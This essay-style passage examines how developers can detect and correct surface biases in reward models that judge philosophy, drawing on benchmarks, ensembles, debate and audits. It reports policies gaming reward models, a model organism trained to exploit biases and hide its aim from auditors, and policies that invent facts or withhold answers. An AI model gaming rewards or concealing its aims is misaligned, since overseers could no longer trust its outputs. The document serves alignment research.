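The best evidence that surface changes affect reward models comes from outside philosophy. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) built *reWordBench* from RewardBench, a popular test in which a reward model has to score the better of two answers higher. They altered the questions and answers in 28 ways that shouldn't change which answer is better. Some changes were trivial, such as putting spaces around punctuation. Others imitated everyday noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back.

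All ten of the leading reward models tested, large and small, became less accurate, and many changes pushed accuracy below chance. Among the seven models that give each answer a numerical score, the most accurate one lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes, so a developer who chose a reward model by its original accuracy could easily have chosen the wrong one.

In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct solution gave its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. The reward models had apparently relied partly on the format, much as a philosophical reward model might rely on citations that happen to accompany good arguments.

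Most of the other changes in reWordBench apply equally to both answers, so they test whether the ranking is stable and don't measure a premium. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 to an answer's score for jargon. If the developer adds jargon to both answers, both scores rise by 0.8 and the ranking stays the same. The model would pass the test and still reward a policy for jargon. To detect the premium, the developer has to change only one of the answers.

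### Looking for cues that nobody listed

A rewriting test can detect only a cue that the developer thought of removing. Several other methods cover many features at once, but each also depends on what she already suspects.

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used regression to estimate how much each of 19 features, including helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence, contributed to the scores of two small reward models, with the other features held fixed. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the texts in 160,800 comparisons for these features. Only one of the reward models had learned from these comparisons.

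The model that hadn't been trained on the comparisons scored an eloquent text 1.40 points higher than an otherwise similar one, while the model that had been trained on them scored it 0.81 points higher. The effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. Training on these human preferences seems to have weakened the reward for style that the model had learned from earlier datasets. But when Revel and colleagues rewrote a random 1% of the comparisons in a different tone, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%.

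Regression takes much less work than certifying rewrites, but it can suggest that a reward model favors fashion when it doesn't. Suppose a reward model scores soundness perfectly and ignores fashion, and that across the essays soundness and fashion each have a variance of one and a correlation of 0.5. If the auditor regresses the scores on fashion alone, fashion will get a weight of 0.5, because fashionable essays tend to be sounder and so score higher. Adding a measure of soundness to the regression removes the error, but experts must then rate every essay.

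The auditor must also list the features to test in advance. Revel and colleagues say their approach doesn't systematically identify unwanted features. An auditor who left "cites a famous philosopher" off the list wouldn't find out that it affected the scores.

A program can instead learn the features from the preference data. It looks for differences between chosen and rejected answers that recur across thousands of pairs, and a language model describes each difference. The auditor no longer needs a list of features, but she has to recognise fashion from the descriptions. For example, "Places the question in a recent debate" could refer to useful context or to name-dropping, and she would have to read the answers to find out which.

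### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

An auditor can also score every possible one-token answer to a question and see which scores highest. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked what the greatest thing ever is and scored every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer, roughly 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma.

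The search requires no list of suspected biases. It found that the reward models systematically undervalued references to certain groups, including Black people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training the models to avoid harmful content. The models also overvalued common words.

For philosophy, an auditor could take an essay that cites someone and replace the cited name with each of a thousand philosophers' names. She could then rank the names by the resulting reward, including names she would never have thought to test individually. She should also try some common surnames that don't belong to famous philosophers, since a high score for "Lewis" might only reflect how common the name is.

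The tester chooses where to put the gap in the argument, so she would still have to suspect that names matter. She could not test every possible paragraph, or even every short phrase, because the number of combinations grows too fast. For longer sequences, Christian and colleagues therefore used a guided search, which can miss the worst cases.

### Signs inside the policy

If these tests miss a bias in the reward model, the policy may still learn to exploit it during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy exploited this so persistently that training collapsed.

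The researchers also looked for signs of such exploitation in the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers a language model computes internally as it processes a text. They sorted answers by hand into those that exploited the reward model and those that didn't. On their measure of similarity, the hidden states of exploiting answers had an average similarity of 0.67 to each other, and those of normal answers had 0.75. The average similarity between the two groups was 0.45.

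The result is promising for apologies, which anyone can spot, but to sort philosophical answers by hand, the auditor would already have to be able to tell fashion from insight. The numbers may also partly reflect shared content, since any two apologies have something in common. A more modest use would be looking for a group of similar answers that becomes common during training while the reward rises, and asking philosophers to read some of them. For this, the auditor would only have to suspect that the answers had changed.

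Huang and colleagues use hidden states to update the reward model while the policy trains. On a test of general preferences, its accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77–79%. But the updates treat the answer that currently scores highest as the winner and the one that scores lowest as the loser. If the reward model already scores the answer that cites Parfit highest, the updates seem more likely to reinforce that tendency than to correct it.

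### Auditing a model that hides its biases

Researchers can train a policy to exploit known biases and conceal them, then test whether auditors can discover what it exploits. Anthropic did this in 2025, with four teams investigating the model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training with the open model Llama 3.3 70B but did not have teams investigate it.

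The model first learned from invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a fondness for film recommendations. The researchers then used pairs of answers to train it to exploit most of these biases, leaving out five, and it learned to exploit those five as well. A policy trained on philosophers' preferences might likewise pick up a general habit of pleasing philosophers and apply it to tastes that the training comparisons barely covered. The analogy is loose, because the model in this experiment had read descriptions of all the biases.

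At this stage, the model often revealed what it was doing when another model questioned it. After further training to hide its aim, it almost never did, even when the questioner knew the biases. Two indirect methods, including asking it to write the user's side of the conversation, also failed. On Anthropic's original model, they had worked in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts.

Looking inside the model was more productive. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They examined the 20 most active features and found one that was active where the model recommended a film, urged the user to vote, or added pointless decimals. If a feature in a philosophical policy were active at famous names, needless hedges and popular framings, an auditor would have good reason to suspect that all three served the same purpose.

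However, the researchers knew the biases before they looked. An auditor who didn't know them might have ignored the feature, because it also responds to chemistry and other technical subjects. The researchers say they aren't sure the feature would have helped an auditing team. An ordinary policy also wouldn't have been trained on documents that group its biases together, so it might not represent them with a single feature.

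### Training on the pairs that the model failed

The rewritten essays that expose a bias can also help to correct it. Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase each answer in their training data, and trained a reward model to give both versions similar scores. The quantity that training minimises is

(R(answer) − human rating)² + 10 × (R(answer) − R(paraphrase))²

where R is the reward. If the paraphrase is a plain version of a fashionable essay, a premium of 0.8 adds 6.4 to this quantity, so training will push hard to reduce it.

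They then compared this reward model with a standard one on reWordBench:

| Questions | Standard model, before and after changes | Trained on paraphrases, before and after changes |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Mathematics and programming | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

Training on paraphrases made the model less accurate on the original questions but reduced how much accuracy it lost from the changes. On three of the four sets, it was also more accurate than the standard model after the changes. The benefit extended to kinds of change it hadn't trained on but, oddly, was less reliable for paraphrases. On the difficult chat questions, paraphrasing lowered the standard model's accuracy by 6.6 points and the new model's by 6.4.

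The new model also seemed better at choosing answers. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers, or its picks were used to train a policy, the new model's results won up to 59% of comparisons. But Llama 3 70B, which had also written the paraphrases, judged these comparisons, and no people checked the results.

Training on paraphrases alone isn't enough for philosophy, because a reward model could satisfy the second term by giving every essay the same score. The developer should also train on pairs with planted flaws, marking the sound version as the winner. The most useful pairs would set a plain, sound essay against a fashionable, broken one, because a model that favours fashion would pick the wrong essay. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the bias towards jargon in a similar way.

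Correcting a bias in a reward model can also create the opposite bias. Reber and colleagues examined a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including one towards length. The improvement on length was smaller than it first appeared, and the model may have begun to penalise complexity. A philosophical reward model trained not to favour technical terms might similarly give low scores to arguments that need them. To prevent this, the training pairs should include essays where removing a technical term makes the argument worse, with the original marked as the better version.

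Retesting the repaired model on the same kinds of rewrite will make it look better than it is. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics (2025)* uses reWordBench to compare several ways of training more robust reward models. A repaired model that judges philosophy would need a similar separate test, with rewrites by a different editor. The test should also include a cue that played no part in the repair. For example, if the developer trained on citations, jargon and hedges, she could test the model on framings, though she would need certifiers from more than one philosophical school to agree that the rewrites preserved the argument.

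## Checking the reward against other judges, later periods and answerable questions

A developer can also show the reward model's highest-scoring essays to another judge, such as a different reward model or a philosopher from another school. That judge's approval supports the reward model's scores only if the two tend to make different mistakes.

Suppose two judges each wrongly approve 30% of fashionable but unsound essays. If their mistakes are independent, both approve 9% of these essays. If their mistakes have a correlation of r, both approve (9 + 21r)%.

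| Correlation between mistakes | Unsound essays that both approve | Share of one judge's mistakes that the other catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 15% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 14% |

More judges don't help much if they share the same taste. If the judges' mistakes have an average correlation of r, a standard formula from survey statistics implies that n judges carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited panel carries no more information than about 1.25 independent judges.

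To estimate r, the developer needs essays that she knows are unsound, because two judges who often agree may both be right. She can use the essays with planted flaws from the rewriting tests. If each judge approves 60 out of 200 unsound essays, they should approve about 18 of the same essays if their mistakes are independent, and about 52 if the correlation is 0.8.

### Panels of language models

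The cheapest extra judge is another language model. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested how often such judges are wrong together when they choose the better of two answers. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

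Stronger judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each chose correctly 91–93% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

The errors of strong and weak models were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five weak judges to six strong ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of its majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% without weak judges. Judges need to be accurate as well as independent, since random guessing also produces independent errors.

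Picking models from different developers may not help much either. Among the strongest models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across companies as among Google's own models. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors if they have the same developer or architecture.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to philosophy, in which nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On the main dataset, the nine models were only as informative as about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. Established methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared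 errors.

"Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 people, so in some of these cases the majority may have been mistaken rather than the models. This is a minor worry for sentences about everyday scenes, but on a conceptual question it would be hard to tell who had made the mistake.

Shared errors often come from an answer that is wrong but attractive. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The critique that found a hidden "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's beliefs was attractive in the same way, so a panel of language models might well have approved it by a large majority.

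### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that a policy can't exploit errors in all of them at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five versions of one base model from scratch, changing only the random seed, and then made five reward models from each version. The reward models were about equally accurate on data like their training data. But when two reward models from different versions each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

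This variety helped on a summarization task. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat those of the starting policy 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the average of five reward models from one base model and 90% for the average of five from different base models. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have shared some of the smaller models' errors.

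The ensembles still failed where all their members made the same mistake. In one experiment, the share of answers written as lists rose from roughly 8% in the preference data to about 50% after training. Preferred and rejected answers contained lists about equally often, so the bias didn't come from people's preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the policy towards texts unlike anything in the data, where all the reward models made the same extrapolation error. If five reward models for philosophy all infer from the value of one citation that ten are better, their average will also favour ten.

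In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built one reward model on Qwen and another on Llama, trained both on the same kinds of comparison, and matched their accuracy, but the two made very different mistakes. The Qwen-based model gave higher scores to confident details, and policies trained on its scores invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and novels in 97–100% of tests. The Llama-based model gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained on its scores left 67–98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Similar biases in philosophy might produce one policy that invents footnotes and another that only lists what a full treatment would have to consider.

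Because the two reward models had such different weaknesses, the researchers also trained a policy on whichever score was lower, so that it had to satisfy both. This policy beat its starting model in 61.4% of comparisons, compared with 66.6% for the policy trained with the Qwen-based model alone. Its answers also became very long, at 728 tokens. Both reward models may have overvalued length, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

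Wang and colleagues also tested whether a policy can better exploit a reward model built on the same base model as itself. Reward models scored such policies about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this advantage didn't grow with optimization. The amount of training data mattered much more. With best-of-64 sampling, 42% of the gain in proxy reward was unsupported by the gold reward when the reward models were trained on 5,000 comparisons, and 17% when they were trained on 80,000. But the gold reward had labeled those comparisons, so more data brought the reward models closer to it. More comparisons from philosophers would likewise bring a reward model closer to whatever fashions those philosophers share.

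### Judges from another school

Philosophers from different traditions probably have more varied tastes than language models from different companies. A historian of philosophy may not be impressed by talk of grounding, and a metaphysician may not care whether an essay quotes Kant in German. If both admire the same essay, neither one's taste can fully explain their agreement.

Disagreement is harder to interpret. Suppose utilitarians like an essay and Kantians reject it. The Kantians may have noticed that some utilitarian jargon adds nothing to the argument, or they may deny a premise about welfare that careful readers have always disputed. The developer can't tell which from an overall verdict, and should ask both groups whether the argument would persuade someone who accepted its premises and, if not, which step fails. Emery Cooper and her fellow raters agreed about the strength of a critique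 while disagreeing about its conclusion, so philosophers can probably judge arguments this way. If the Kantians identify a weak step and the utilitarians then agree that they had overlooked it, the developer has found a real mistake.

Rewarding only essays that both schools approve would be risky. If each school rejects 20% of sound essays, for unrelated reasons, 36% of them will fail. A policy trained this way would also learn to avoid any claim that either school dislikes, most easily by hedging. I'd rather use one school's approval in the reward and have the other school inspect a sample of essays after training.

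Somebody also has to choose the schools. A commenter in an online discussion with Wei Dai was optimistic that, if alignment went well, letting alignment researchers label the training data would produce philosophy the commenter found satisfying, because almost all prominent researchers in the commenter's community share the commenter's anti-realist, reductionist style of reasoning. The prediction is probably correct, but a moral realist could make the same one about a panel of moral realists. Both would be satisfied without learning whether the other school had noticed something their own had missed.

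A panel that looks diverse on average can still have this problem. If three of five raters trained in the same department, their shared taste decides every majority vote, even though most pairs of raters have little in common. Hossain and colleagues similarly found that when model judges' errors were concentrated in one group, the average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. The developer should therefore look at which raters err together, as well as how often.

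### Earlier and later philosophers

Philosophers a century from now won't share most of today's fashions, but a developer can't wait that long to test a reward model against their judgments. She can instead train one on the judgments of an earlier period and check how it scores work that philosophers later came to see differently.

An ordinary language model is a poor starting point because its training text includes later judgments of the philosophy being scored. That text calls "On Denoting" a classic, for example, so a reward model built on such a model might score Russell highly for his reputation. Researchers have recently trained language models only on old texts. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from before 1913. They also wrote a test with 2,344 historical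 events to measure the model's knowledge and check whether any of it comes from after the cutoff. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models limited to text from before 1918, mentions a family called Ranke-4B with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), about a similar model of Classical Chinese, cites a 13-billion-parameter model "from 1930" called talkie.

Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability", published in 1931, would make a good test case. It explained how to measure a person's degrees of belief by the bets she would accept, and philosophers mostly neglected it for decades. If a model's training text stops in 1930, that text can't include the paper or anyone's praise of it.

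But one neglected masterpiece is weak evidence, so the developer could collect 40 pairs of works that were both ignored at first, where philosophers later came to value only one. The works' early reception would then not help a reward model fitted to the period's judgments to tell them apart. If the model scored the rehabilitated work higher in 28 of the 40 pairs, when chance would give about 20, it would probably have learned something beyond what was popular. Both works in a pair should be on similar topics, since otherwise the model might only be predicting which subject would become important.

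A bad result would be harder to interpret. TypewriterLM is small and was trained on little text by current standards, so a reward model built on it may be unable to follow Ramsey's argument and may rely on style instead. The developer should first check that the model can detect simple planted flaws in prose of the time.

Carlsmith's point that a consensus may be wrong is a more basic objection. He says points of consensus in philosophy feel "much less like 'ground truth'" to him than experimental results do. I think he is right, but the test only needs later philosophers to make different mistakes from earlier ones, as with any two judges used to check each other.

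Judges from later periods may not be different enough from earlier ones. Many of the philosophers who now rank Russell above the idealists of 1905 learned philosophy in a tradition he helped to found. Their teachers' teachers admired him, and they may have inherited the admiration along with the arguments. The most convincing cases would be works that several later traditions came to value independently, but there can't be many of those.

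### Questions that have since been answered

Carlsmith contrasts philosophy with other conceptual fields that eventually get empirical feedback. People can grade old forecasts, for example, or examine arguments for the safety of a product that has since been used. He thinks philosophy, and especially ethics, never gets this kind of feedback.

For ethics that seems right, but researchers have found evidence on a few old philosophical disputes. In 1688, William Molyneux asked John Locke whether a man born blind who gained his sight could tell a cube from a sphere by looking. Locke and Berkeley thought not, while Leibniz thought the man could if he knew which two shapes to expect. In 2011, Richard Held and colleagues reported tests on five young people in India who had just gained their sight. At first they did little better than chance at matching what they saw to what they had touched, though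 they soon improved. Proofs have settled other disputes. Mathematicians could reasonably hope that one consistent set of axioms would prove every truth of arithmetic until 1931, when Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent set anyone could actually list would do so.

A developer could restate the old arguments in plain modern prose, remove the names and see which ones a reward model scores higher. Across many disputes, the arguments for the side that turned out to be right should be better on average, so a reward model that scores both sides about the same probably isn't responding to the quality of the reasoning. It shouldn't favor the right side in every dispute, though, because a good argument can have a false conclusion.

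Current language models have read about Molyneux and Gödel, so new results would make better tests than old ones. For instance, someone who has just proved that no voting rule can satisfy a certain set of conditions could hold back the proof for a week. During that week, philosophers would compare informal arguments on both sides, and the reward model would score the same arguments. This would test the philosophers as well as the reward model. If a fashionable argument for the wrong answer impressed most of the philosophers, the developer would learn something about their judgment that she couldn't learn from questions without known answers.

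Forecasts of research success provide many more answerable questions. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from machine learning papers. For each pair, a model had to predict which idea had scored better on a particular benchmark. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version that explained its reasoning before answering was right 71.4% of the time.

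The labels here differ from those of the citation judge that Tong and colleagues built, because an idea that excited everyone gets no credit if it performed badly. Mule and colleagues removed results, years and the names of authors and models from the descriptions, and they report that their models were robust to paraphrasing and transferred to benchmarks in other fields. But they acknowledge that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail in practice. An unoriginal or badly argued idea can also succeed, so a model that predicts benchmark scores may have learned which techniques tend to work without learning to tell a good argument from a bad one.

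It is doubtful that skill at answerable questions carries over to philosophy. Cooper and colleagues guessed that training in mathematics and programming mostly doesn't transfer to it. The philosophical disputes that people settle are also unusual, because they tend to be closest to science or mathematics. A model trained on them could learn to give less credit to an appealing intuition about vision and still overrate one about personal identity.

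A developer could test this by training a reward model only on settled disputes and measuring its flaw penalty on philosophical essays before and after. If the penalty rises for equivocations and invalid steps, some of the skill has transferred. I expect the fashion premium to change less, since the fashions in old arguments about vision have little in common with those in current philosophy.

### Debate

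A developer can have another language model argue against the essay instead of looking for a judge with different tastes. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers, a person decides which model won, and both models learn from the verdict. The researchers hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

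Debate seems well suited to exposing fashions that philosophers would disown on reflection. The philosopher who favoured citations of Parfit changed her mind once someone pointed out the pattern, and an opponent trying to win a debate has a reason to point it out every time. Debate won't correct for a framing that the whole community would stand by, because the judge would reject the objection.

The best-known evidence comes from questions about long stories, like the ones in Wen and colleagues' experiment. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two models that had read a story debate the answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the story then chose an answer, and they could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared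 with 48% without one.

In that experiment, though, the debaters helped mainly by supplying facts from a text that the judges couldn't see. A philosopher reading an essay already has the whole argument and may only lack the time or skill to find the mistake. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested both situations in 2024 with language models as judges. Judges did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judges lacked, but the results were mixed when there was no such text.

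Long arguments cause another difficulty. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments with so many steps that neither debater can find the flawed one, even when the honest debater is fairly sure the conclusion is false. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99% certain. If the steps are independent, the chance they are all correct is only about 37%. But the honest debater has to admit that any single step the judge asks about is almost certainly correct.

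The judge could respond by distrusting all long arguments, but that would penalize sound ones too. The problem is worse in philosophy because the meanings of words can drift. An essay might begin with "harm" meaning pain and end with it meaning any thwarted wish. The shift within each paragraph could be so small that an opponent who objected to it would sound pedantic.

### Spending trusted judgments

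All these comparisons eventually need judgments the developer trusts, such as the verdicts of philosophers who have worked through an argument for an hour and discussed it with critics. These judgments are expensive, so it matters how she uses them.

During training, Wang and colleagues checked a random share of the policy's answers with a gold reward, which replaced the proxy reward for those answers. If the proxy had overrated an answer by an unusual amount, the policy also received a penalty. The researchers made the penalty smaller when they checked more often, to keep the expected penalty the same. Two language models then judged how often the trained policy beat its starting model.

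| Answers checked | Size of fine | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% | 20 | about 71% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, partly because a few heavily penalized answers could dominate a training step. But the policy generated about 307,000 answers during training. Checking 5% of them at ten minutes each would take one philosopher about 15 months, and checking 20% would take five years.

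The team also tried checking only answers on which two reward models disagreed strongly. This gave the highest win rate of any method that checked only some of the answers, 73.1%, but the policy's answers drifted until 8.2% of them qualified for a check instead of the planned 5%. Per check, it was about as efficient as choosing answers at random. For detecting philosophical fashion, random checks seem better to me, because reward models that favor the same fashion won't disagree about the essays that exploit it.

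A developer who only wants to know whether optimization has gone too far needs fewer judgments. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that best-of-n sampling depends almost entirely on the top of the reward model's ranking. With 64 samples, half of the chosen answers come from roughly the top 1%. A reward model can therefore rank most answers well and still fail on the ones that get chosen. Their test, tail calibration, checks whether the highest-scoring answers are better than the average answer to the same question.

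They applied the test to 65 pairs of a task and a reward model. In six pairs, all involving programming, the top eighth of the answers was worse than average. The test predicted very well where limiting the number of samples would help, but no better than ordinary ranking accuracy did. A measure that used only the spread of the scores, without any labels, did worse than chance. All the tasks had answers that a program could check.

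In philosophy, the developer could have a policy write 32 answers to each of 100 questions. For each question, philosophers would rate the four answers the reward model scored highest and four random ones, without knowing which were which. At half an hour per answer, the 800 ratings would take about 400 hours. They would be misleading if the philosophers had the same biases as the reward model.

Trusted judgments also have to measure what the judge is supposed to check. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers a judge that checks only one requirement of a good answer, while the developer evaluates the judge by whether the whole answer succeeds. As the policy learns to meet that requirement, a larger share of the remaining failures have other causes, so even a judge that checks the requirement perfectly starts to look useless.

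Suppose philosophers approve an essay only if it is both sound and fashionable, and a developer has a judge that detects soundness perfectly. She tests how often it scores an approved essay above a rejected one, counting ties as half. Once the policy has improved so much that 90% of the rejected essays are sound but unfashionable, the judge ties on those and gets 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Another judge might be right 80% of the time when the rejected essay is unsound and 90% of the time when it is sound but unfashionable. That judge gets 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 89%. The policy's improvement in soundness would therefore lead the developer to replace the judge of soundness with one that mostly detects fashion.

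Cieślak and Łubiński saw the damage in a study of programs that analyse heart recordings, where the judge had to predict whether a program would fit a device's time and memory limits. Retraining the judge on overall success made these predictions worse in every comparison. Labelling whether programs met the limits wasn't always enough, because the improved policy produced too few failures for the judge to learn from. Mixing in failures from before training prevented the damage. A developer working on philosophy should likewise have experts label soundness separately from approval, and keep a collection of unsound essays even after the policy has stopped writing them.

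Language models could do some of the labelling. But Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. With such a judge, a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 verdicts from philosophers would still have to collect at least 500.
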